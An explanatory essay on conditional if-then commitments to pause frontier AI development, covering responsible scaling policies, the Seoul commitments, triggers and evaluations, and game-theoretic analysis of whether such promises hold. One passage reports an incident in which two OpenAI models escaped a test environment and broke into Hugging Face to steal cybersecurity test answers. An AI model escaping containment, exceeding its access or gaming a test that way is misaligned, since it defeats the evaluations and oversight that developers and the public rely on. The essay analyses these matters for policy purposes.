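# Conditional commitments to pause AI: agreed early, triggered by later evidence

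## What is a conditional commitment to pause AI?

A conditional commitment to pause AI is a promise to stop developing or deploying AI systems if they reach a specified dangerous capability before adequate safeguards are ready. People in AI policy mostly call it an if-then commitment. It applies to frontier developers, the few companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies cannot know in advance which future model will be the first that could, for example, help an amateur make a chemical weapon. A conditional commitment lets them agree now on what they would do if that happens, while they keep building and test each new model.

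Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described its general form in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. The developer therefore has to pause only if the safeguards aren't ready when the capability appears.

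### Origins in 2023 and 2024

The idea took shape at ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked each developer to publish the level of capability it could handle with its current protections and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous. ("Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable.) METR offered this as a first step that companies could take on their own, and expected voluntary promises to be too weak without other measures. Anthropic (2023) had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September, crediting ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano with the framework. The company has revised it repeatedly, reaching version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in April 2026.

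Academic scientists soon proposed the same approach for governments. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Until such regulation was complete, they wanted the major companies to set out if-then commitments in enough detail for outsiders to scrutinise.

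One day after the Science paper came out, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies themselves set the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may also change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why.

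Each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve published policies, and METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had still published none.

### The parts of the promise

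Karnofsky's worked example is about chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make them, and very few of those people want to. An expert could probably coach a novice remotely by looking at photographs of the work and diagnosing what went wrong. A model that could do the same would give anyone with access to it expert help.

The *trigger* is the observable condition that activates the promise. In the example, it is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky's illustrative figures assume a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise, and a chance of success above 10 percent. He left open what counts as catastrophic, but mentioned the Covid-19 pandemic, with its 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of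 reference. Few of the triggers that companies have written are this exact. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the companies' thresholds as still largely qualitative.

A trigger also needs a baseline for judging whether a model adds danger. In 2023, Anthropic used search engines and textbooks as its baseline and excluded other companies' language models, so that one dangerous model on the market could not excuse another. Meta promises to halt development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this test for measuring risk against existing capabilities. Under Meta's wording, a rival's equally dangerous model could prevent the trigger from being met.

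To find out whether a model has reached the trigger, the developer runs a *capability evaluation*, a test of what an AI system can do. Ideally, evaluators would recruit talented non-experts, give some of them the model, tell everyone to build and release the weapon, and compare the groups. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless pathogen. They can also have a human expert give advice by chat, see where it helps most, and turn the transcripts into automatic tests. The most common method, at least when Karnofsky was writing, was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are deliberately much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a useful adviser to a weapon-maker, but a good score is only weak evidence that it would be.

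A developer needs warning before a model gains a dangerous capability, so it sets the alarm to go off early. Under its first policy, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and to set the alarm at about one sixth of the amount considered dangerous. A model just under the alarm at one test would then have at most two thirds of the dangerous amount at the next. This calculation makes the large assumption that capability rises smoothly with compute and that the tests reveal what the model can do.

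The example has two *required safeguards*. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the weapons advice, and it may store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both safeguards are needed, because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. To pass, the deployment protections must withstand a "red team" of specialists who try to extract the advice.

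If a safeguard is missing, the *pause* begins, and what stops depends on which safeguard is missing. In METR's 2023 bioweapon example, a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not release the model or even let its own staff use it. A developer that cannot protect the weights should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improves. Karnofsky went a little further and said the developer should not even store the model, which in practice means halting development once the warning signs appear. Delaying a release postpones the income from one product, while halting training can make a company lose its place among the leaders.

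The *release condition* is whatever the developer must show before the pause ends. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a halted training run to restart in two cases. If staff established that the alarm was false, they would write better tests before restarting. If the model really was close to the danger level, the company would first define the next level of safety measures and put the ones for containing the model into effect. The policy set no time limit. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause, because adequate protection could depend on advances in basic science that nobody can schedule.

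Most of the early designs also have an *escape clause*, a written exception that lets the developer stop complying, usually because a rival is not. The versions differ a lot in how easily they open. Karnofsky's short sample wording lets a company out if some actor that does not follow the commitments is close to building more capable models. METR would require the company to exhaust its other options first, and then to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. Anthropic in 2023 had in mind an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose recklessness was likely to bring on an imminent global catastrophe, and promised to consult governments before loosening anything. Hardly any commercial competitor would meet that description, whereas a careless competitor about to take the lead, which is all that Karnofsky's wording needs, is a fairly ordinary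 event in a race. (In 2024 he hoped it was not imminent, since the likely leaders had all shown interest in making commitments of their own.)

In the first policies, the company itself decided whether any of these conditions had been met. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to report every quarter to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies, and it promised a channel for staff to report breaches. But the board could also approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the people who would be accountable for the cost of a pause could rewrite the rule that required it. Karnofsky expected outside auditors, and later regulators, to take over part of the judging.

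### Who carries it, and whether it depends on others

A conditional commitment to pause AI can be made in a company's own policy, a law or a treaty. Nearly all of these commitments so far are in company policies. Of the twelve policies that METR examined in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. These counts include many weak clauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the promises to halt development and gave no company more than half marks. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

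The newsletter Transformer pointed out that a government can require companies to write and keep their own if-then commitments, or it can write the commitments itself. California's Senate Bill 53 takes the first, lighter approach. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets its capability thresholds. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for the second approach, with governments ready to halt development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities until protections are adequate.

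A treaty would extend the promise to states, and METR listed treaties and conditional sanctions among the eventual means of enforcement. The closest Seoul came to this was a ministerial statement in which, the UK government announced, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Such thresholds could serve as triggers for a pause, but the nations did not promise to stop if they were crossed.

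A commitment can be unilateral or reciprocal. A unilateral commitment binds a developer regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic, in its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, described its first policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting". A reciprocal commitment binds each party only while the others comply. The slowdown proposals of September 2026 are closer to this kind. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said AI development needs to slow down, and that the industry's proposals depended on mutual collaboration and to some extent on regulation. In practice, a unilateral commitment with a generous escape clause is similar to a reciprocal one, although no other party has agreed to anything.

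### How it differs from pausing now, or waiting

Some people want AI development to slow or stop without waiting for a trigger. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a recent example, Team Human, as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Early supporters of conditional commitments disagreed about how these commitments relate to an immediate pause. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that pause advocates lacked a coherent policy and that "evaluation-gated scaling", in which a developer's permission to continue depends on test results, gave them a concrete one. METR was more careful, editing its page after a month because readers worried that it presented a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate pause that could be achieved globally and reliably.

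The other alternative is to make no rule and deal with each danger as it appears. Legislators often prefer this because of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Transformer objected that if lawmakers start only when a model crosses the line, and then need another 24 months, the law may come too late.

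An immediate pause, a conditional commitment and case-by-case decisions differ mainly in their default while the evidence is unclear. Under an immediate pause, development stays stopped until someone shows that it is safe to continue. Under a conditional commitment, development continues until a test produces a worrying result, and the developer must then show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. Deciding case by case sets no default, so the argument about whether to stop begins only after the worrying result, when a model may already be finished and ready for release.

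A conditional commitment is meant to settle the argument over whether to pause in advance, when the party making it has little to lose. When Anthropic made its commitments in 2023, it noted that they did not alter any current use of its models, which were all below the trigger. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, which suggests it knew that a pause might be expensive. Huamani and Chan reported that by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI had postponed its own beyond the end of the year. By the time a commitment is triggered, keeping it may mean that a company gives up its lead, or a state its advantage over a rival. It is uncertain whether the party will still keep its commitment then, and whether anything can make it do so if it won't.

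## Why agree now to a pause that starts later?

While researchers were designing the first conditional commitments in 2023, other people wanted AI development to stop at once. A typical proposal would have banned training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Some supporters of conditional commitments thought an immediate pause on frontier development would be safer if the whole world kept to it. Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that such a pause, if it were lasting, enforced and extended to some production of computing hardware, would reduce risk more than even very good company policies could. But he thought it would have major downsides, and he didn't expect it to happen without much clearer evidence of danger. He thought conditional policies could get most of the benefit and would appeal to people with a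 wider range of beliefs. He roughly guessed that a very good policy, properly implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, provided that strong signs of dangerous capabilities appeared before any catastrophe.

### What the delay buys

An immediate pause in training would be a loss for companies that have already bought the chips and hired the staff. Fewer people have a reason to fight a conditional commitment, because companies lose nothing on the day they sign it.

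A conditional commitment also needs less agreement about the danger. Some people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe at all, some expect engineers to solve the problems in time, and some worry more about the United States losing its lead. All of them would probably oppose a halt to training today, but they might accept that nobody should build a system that is clearly very dangerous. The doubters expect the trigger never to be met, so they think the promise would require almost nothing of them. Holden Karnofsky was counting on this broad support. In the discussion below his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he quoted his 2023 reasoning that people who didn't share his estimates of the risk should support these policies too. But people who agree on what to do about a dangerous system can still disagree about whether a particular system is dangerous.

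Early on, the parties may also be unsure who will be ahead when the trigger fires. A company that could end up first or third has reason to want a rule that is fair in either position. Later, the leader knows it has the most to lose, and its rivals know what they would gain if it stopped. Karnofsky, who has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would already treat a rival's unilateral pause as an opportunity.

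For states, this argument may have come too late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Both governments can therefore see who is ahead. But Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw.

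Another argument for a later pause is that safety researchers would have better models to study and work with. Karnofsky judged in February 2026 that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point Anthropic's original policy implied. He thought the 2023 pause would have sacrificed a lot of useful work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and prevented almost no catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes a commentator who had come round to a similar view. This person thought a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that six extra months might be decisive now because AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers so much.

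The benefit of waiting is limited because the models that would help most with alignment are also the most dangerous to build. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems could solve alignment quickly, or that anyone could be confident those systems were trustworthy. For the pause to start when it's most useful, the trigger has to be set close to the point where models become too dangerous, but not past it, and nobody knows exactly where that point is.

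An early pause might also make AI progress faster after it ends than it would have been without a pause. If training stops but chip factories keep running, developers will have far more computing power when training resumes. Christiano saw this as a main risk of pausing large training runs only in the West, along with development moving to laxer countries. One reader replied that historical research had found no precedent for such a rebound. A conditional pause could cause a rebound too, but if it is short and comes later, unused hardware has less time to accumulate.

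The last argument is that evidence should increase the will to pause. A pause that begins when people can see the danger may last longer and have support from more countries, so it could give researchers more time in total despite starting later. Events in July 2026 partly support this. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, whom it calls a leading proponent of acceleration, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training and that the world might have to pace AI development.

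Ordinary test results have had less effect. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from its models was low. Karnofsky reported that more than nine months later, after a lot of work including a randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects developers to remain this uncertain for a long time, and thinks a company that paused alone during that period would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. A break-in at another company can change minds quickly, but the triggers companies have written depend mostly on test results.

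### What a signature costs

The low cost of signing can be worked out with a simple formula. Suppose a pause in training would cost a company K if it happened. The company puts the chance that the trigger fires at p, expects it to fire in t years, and discounts future costs at a yearly rate r. It also has some idea, q, of how likely it is to comply when the time comes. The expected cost of signing today is then

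p × q × K / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a pause would cost a company 100 (K) and start in five years (t), and the discount rate is 10 percent (r). If the company puts the chance of the trigger at 30 percent and is certain to comply, the expected cost of signing is 0.3 × 100 / 1.1^5, or about 18.6, compared with 100 for pausing today. The expected cost is much smaller for a signer that thinks the trigger is very unlikely or doesn't intend to comply.

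| Signer | Chance the trigger fires | Chance of complying | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the risk seriously and will comply | 30% | 100% | 18.6 |
| Takes the risk seriously but probably won't comply | 30% | 20% | 3.7 |
| Sceptic who would comply | 2% | 100% | 1.2 |

All three sign the same text, and an outsider can't tell them apart. The sceptic and the company that will probably break its word expect to give up little by signing, so both come out ahead if signing brings benefits worth 5, such as goodwill or lighter regulation. With the same benefits, the company that takes the promise most seriously loses 13.6, unless it values the pause for its own sake. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that anyone will stop.

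If the trigger fires, the probability and the discount no longer apply, and complying costs the full 100, whatever the company believed when it signed. The formula leaves out any penalty for breaking the promise. The next section covers whether such penalties can be large enough. Karnofsky expects that companies that made the commitment only to look good will abandon it "at the point where it would clearly bite".

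He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. When he helped METR promote these policies in 2023, he wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and reach some common understanding of the risks. A company might do all of this before any trigger is met, even if it would later have broken its promise to pause. On this view, an early commitment can be useful even if it is unreliable, as long as nobody counts on the pause happening.

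### The case against waiting

People who want to pause now think the trigger may come too late. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting frontier development, drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They considered waiting but rejected it because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop a dangerous capability. They would instead set a cautious limit now to avoid the risk of overshooting.

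They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments must ban further training and also control who runs the system, which takes more intrusive inspection. If the system can do AI research, it may find more efficient training methods that weaken any limit on hardware.

Delay also makes enforcement harder. AI chips spread, and states may build secret facilities. Training methods improve too, and on past trends the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. If the trend continues, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the monitoring threshold.

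Supporters of an immediate pause argued in 2023 that waiting for the danger to appear would leave too little time to negotiate a treaty. Climate treaty talks can take a decade or more just to convene. Even narrow nuclear talks between two countries take years to start and then another three or four to finish.

Slow negotiations are a reason to start early, but governments can also start early on a conditional pause. To reduce the risk of overshooting, the parties can set the trigger low. One suggestion from 2023 was to pause once a model passed ten of the tasks that ARC Evals used to test whether AI could operate on its own. Christiano thought it well over 90 percent likely that Anthropic's first threshold would be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe.

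However, the lower the trigger, the sooner it is likely to fire, and the more a conditional pause resembles an immediate one. If the company in the example expected a 90 percent chance of the trigger firing within a year, its expected loss from signing would be about 82 instead of 18.6. The agreement would presumably also lose much of its support from sceptics and competitors, who signed because they expected to give up little.

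A trigger based on capability evaluations also seems unable to meet the demand to stop before a dangerous system exists, because evaluators need a model to test. Frequent tests during training help only if capabilities rise smoothly, as Anthropic's 2023 plan assumed. The two sides disagree about whether progress is that smooth. A conditional pause can start in time if dangerous capabilities arrive gradually, with weaker versions first, but the case for stopping early is much stronger if a model can go from being a useful assistant to automating AI research between two tests.

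Calling for an immediate pause is risky because a partial pause could be worse than none. A campaign for a global halt might produce a ban in only a few countries, a ban on large training runs that leaves developers free to improve their methods, or rules so loose that only careful companies obey them. A conditional pause that binds only one company has the same problem. To avoid this, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers pause together whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

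The two camps differ less in practice than they seem to. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building between countries. Supporters of a conditional pause would want most of those early stages too.

### Did the conditional strategy use up the effort?

By 2026 people were also debating whether the conditional strategy had been a mistake. In February, Anthropic dropped its policy's implied promise to pause alone, and Karnofsky, who had led the revision, explained why in his post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied by criticizing the whole approach.

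According to Habryka, the AI safety community could have taken either of two approaches around 2023. It could tell policymakers that AI was already moving too fast and ask for direct limits, such as on the computing power companies could use for training. Or it could ask for conditional commitments, which didn't require anyone to believe that the danger was close. He estimated that about 60 percent of the field's people and funding went into conditional commitments. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research worked on tests that could serve as triggers, while people inside companies and governments worked on the promised responses. Habryka said this work had produced neither triggers nor responses ("There are no ifs, there are also no thens").

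Taken literally, this is too strong, because sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments and several published policies contain conditions for halting. But Habryka doesn't count a promise as a commitment if the company can change it at any time. He also argued that lawmakers had shown more interest in direct limits. His examples were California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms (the governor vetoed it in 2024), calls in Congress for a moratorium on building data centres, and the European Union's AI Act, which applies to frontier developers whether or not a dangerous capability has appeared. He wasn't asking for a pause in 2023, and thought one would have been useful mainly for making later pauses more likely.

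Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. Political will for slowing AI enough to make it safe had fallen well short of his hopes. This had hurt conditional commitments, but he thought it was even worse news for movements that wanted to pause now. He had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs, and more for regulation based on tests. The idea that companies should test for dangerous capabilities and add matching safeguards had also changed how they behaved. He also disputed the history, saying that work on evaluations came before conditional commitments and had other uses, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that only two or three of its staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining, although another commenter listed more than a dozen who had long been part of the field.

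This exchange can't show which strategy would have worked better, because nobody tried the alternative. If Habryka is right about where the effort went, few people worked on direct limits, so their poor results are weak evidence of how they would have done with more people. Conditional commitments had many capable people behind them, yet Karnofsky himself says that lawmakers have not come close to requiring a pause under set conditions. This counts against the commitments as a route to a pause, but much less as a way to get companies to build safeguards. Evan Hubinger, who had called these policies "pauses done right" in 2023, conceded part of the point in the same discussion. He wrote that his argument had always depended on governments turning the policies into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

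### Preparing to pause without a trigger

Five months later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a different proposal in a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An early count quoted by Mowshowitz suggested that almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

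The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those "technical and governance tools", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party, rather than a pause itself.

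The letter has no trigger, no required safeguards and no promise to stop, so even people who disagree about what would count as dangerous could sign it. This gives it broader appeal than a conditional commitment. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for it. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, signed because he thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow down.

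Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the breadth made the wording less honest. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, Soares complained that it played down a serious chance of human extinction. He said that if experts disagreed in the same way about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it for the signatures.

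Governments can answer the complaint that treaties take years by starting work on inspection and monitoring while they still disagree about the danger. Both an immediate pause and a conditional one would need those tools. But without an agreed rule for when to pause, a government that has the tools must still make that decision itself, possibly during an emergency and while its own companies are in the lead.

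A week after the letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* returned to the question of a threshold, interpreting "pacing" as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. In November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits together and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This is another if-then commitment, but rival companies would have to make it jointly.

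## Does an early promise still bind once breaking it pays more?

When the trigger is met, each party that signed must decide again whether to pause. It signed when a pause was far off and required little of it, but pausing now may mean losing its place at the front of AI development. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. A party would gain from binding its future self, but it will prefer to break the promise when the time comes, and others can predict this. The classic works on the problem, which cover house sales, cartels, economic policy and war, give little reason to think that making a promise early makes it stronger.

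### Plans that stop being the best choice

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do badly by choosing the best policy at every moment, even if its goals never change and it knows exactly what its policies will do. One example is a flood plain. The government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it might announce that it won't pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the best policy. So they build, and the government pays for the dams after all.

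The second example, patents, is closer to a promise to pause. A government offers patents to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, it would be more efficient to let everyone use it, because the inventor no longer needs the encouragement. Similarly, a developer that promises to pause gets goodwill, and perhaps lighter regulation, before the trigger is met. After that, the promise is mostly a disadvantage. Governments still honour patents, presumably because they want to encourage future inventions. A developer that expects to face the trigger only once has less reason to keep its promise.

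Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers all the future effects of each decision, so short-sightedness does not explain the problem. The policymaker can't change what people decided earlier, when they were guessing how it would behave. A careful and well-meaning board could therefore look honestly at the evidence when the trigger fires and still decide against the pause it promised. In the flood plain example, the solution is a law against building there, so that the government never has to make the later choice.

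### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes how people deliberately give up a choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so he won't believe the buyer who says $16,000 is his limit. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $18,000 would then cost him $23,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to believe he would walk away.

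The bet is weak because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and so negotiate with that person instead of the buyer. This matters for company policies, because the people who can cancel the promise often work for the company that made it. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the company's trust, so the promise was close to a bet the company made with itself.

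Schelling thought an agreement needs a binding promise whenever it leaves anyone with a reason to cheat. He pointed out that companies' legal "right to be sued" allows them to borrow money and sign contracts. Outside the law, he found no simple and universal way for people or nations to commit themselves.

He also warned against leaving room for judgment. If someone threatens to punish behaviour that crosses a vaguely defined limit, both sides will want to agree that nobody has crossed it, since punishment would hurt them both. The same could happen with a vague trigger for a pause. If all the signatories would lose money by stopping, they can all find reasons to decide that the test results don't meet the trigger.

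### A condition for keeping the promise

A single condition can bring these ideas together. It is the usual test for whether cooperation survives in a repeated game, with terms added for catastrophe and for sanctions. A party keeps its promise if

g − dL − S ≤ q × D(c − p) / (1 − D)

The left side is what the party expects to gain by defecting now. The temptation, g, is the immediate gain from defecting compared with complying. The left side equals g minus any sanction, S, and minus the added chance of catastrophe from defecting, d, multiplied by the loss the party would suffer in a catastrophe, L.

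The right side is what the party expects to lose later by defecting. Each period is worth c to the party while cooperation lasts and p after it collapses. The discount factor, D, is how much the next period counts compared with this one. The chance that the others will still be able to punish the party by ending their cooperation for good is q. If they can't, the party loses nothing later.

Let c be 3, p be 1 and D be 0.9. If punishment is certain, the right side is 0.9 × 2 / 0.1, or 18. The loss from a catastrophe, L, is 100 throughout.

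| What the party faces | g | d | S | q | Gain now | Loss later | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from defecting | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 18 | Yes |
| A much bigger prize | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 18 | No |
| The same prize, with a 30% added chance of catastrophe | 40 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 18 | Yes |
| Others can probably no longer punish | 40 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 10 | 5.4 | No |
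| A sanction of 5 | 40 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 5 | 5.4 | Yes |
| The same sanction, but the party believes the added chance is 10% | 40 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.3 | 25 | 5.4 | No |

The condition does not depend on whether or when a party signed, so a party that signed three years ago will do the same thing as one that never signed if both face the same numbers.

The last row is the most awkward for a conditional commitment, because a party acts on its own belief about the danger, whatever the real danger is. If a party puts the added chance at 10 percent, the sanction needed to hold it to its promise would be about 25 instead of 5. L also includes only the losses that the party would bear itself or cares about. A company that cared about half of the damage, because most of it would fall on strangers, would defect in the fifth row too.

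The numbers are invented, and the condition simplifies the real decision in several ways. For instance, a catastrophe might leave nobody who could cooperate or punish, so L has to include everything the party would have enjoyed afterwards.

### What happens to the terms when the trigger fires

An AI model capable enough to cross the trigger would probably also be worth a lot of money or give a military advantage, so g, the gain from breaking the promise, rises just when the promise falls due. Cartels face the same problem. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984; revised version published 1986) models companies that keep prices high without a contract, each going along because the others would start a price war if it didn't. Cheating is most tempting in a boom, because the gain from it depends on demand today, while the loss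 from a price war depends on average demand in the years to come.

Suppose four companies each earn 10 at an agreed price. By undercutting the others slightly, one company could take the whole market and gain another 30. If a price war would then cost it 50 in future profits, it keeps to the agreement. When demand doubles, each company earns 20 and undercutting gains another 60, which is more than the 50 lost in a price war, so the agreement can't survive at that price.

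In the model, though, the cartel survives by lowering its price until each company earns just under 17, which makes cheating worth no more than 50. If the companies could choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition, a strong boom would end their cooperation. A promise to halt all training looks more like that all-or-nothing choice, whereas a rule that let developers continue more slowly or with smaller models would have limits that could be adjusted.

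Price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s came when demand was high, and cement prices tended to fall in good times. Rotemberg and Saloner relied on these data because, they admitted, a model could also produce price wars that start in recessions, as economists who study industries commonly believed. This evidence covers only a few industries, but cartels are a reasonable comparison for a pause without legal backing, since their members can't take a cheat to court either.

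The comparison may overstate how well AI agreements would hold. After a boom, the companies are still there to punish whoever cheated, but in an AI race the defector may end up too far ahead for anyone to punish. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how such rapid shifts in power can undermine agreements. Suppose a weak but fast-growing state tries to avoid a war by promising its stronger neighbour a generous share of some territory for years to come. Once it has grown, it will be able to demand more, and it can't bind itself now to keep the promise. The neighbour foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage, although both would have preferred the deal.

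The deal fails when the shift in power in one period is bigger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy 20 percent of what they are disputing, and both care a lot about the future, war breaks out if the weaker state expects its chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. They can still reach an agreement if the expected rise is smaller.

In the condition, a rapid shift in power mainly lowers q. A developer that expects a decisive lead before its rivals can respond has little to fear from them. It also can't convincingly promise to share the benefits later, because nobody could enforce the promise. A rival that understands this has reason to defect first, possibly before the trigger fires.

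The future may also count for less. Suppose each year there is an even chance that somebody wins the race outright and the contest ends. A payoff next year is then worth 0.45 instead of 0.9, and the right side of the condition drops from 18 to about 1.6, even if punishment is certain.

Whether a promise holds also depends on how quickly the other parties notice a violation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) works out how long a violation can go undetected before an agreement stops being worth keeping. In his model, a cheater gains a certain amount per year until the other side detects the cheating and responds. Suppose a party gains 0.5 a year from the agreement, loses 0.5 a year if it collapses, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year. If cheating is worth 2 a year, the agreement can survive a delay of about five years. If it is worth 10 a year,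 the limit is one year, and at 40 a year it is three months. Detection and response therefore have to be faster as the gain from cheating grows, and governments can't build an inspection system in three months.

### What signing early can change

Signing can still help if it leads the parties to change the numbers. They can agree early on penalties that they would never accept later, which raises S. They can set up inspections while there is little to hide, so that they catch a violation while they can still respond, which raises q. If they run tests together for several years, their beliefs about the danger may also move closer. This could matter most, since the party in the fifth row of the table complies at a 30 percent chance of catastrophe but would defect at 29 percent.

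They could also make cooperation worth more by linking the pause to another benefit. If members got access to trade or computing worth another 2 a year, c would be 5 and the right side would double. With q at 0.3, it would be 10.8, just enough to keep the party in the fourth row from breaking the agreement without any sanction. Schelling describes this kind of linking for cases where one party has to make a sacrifice and the others can't simply pay for it.

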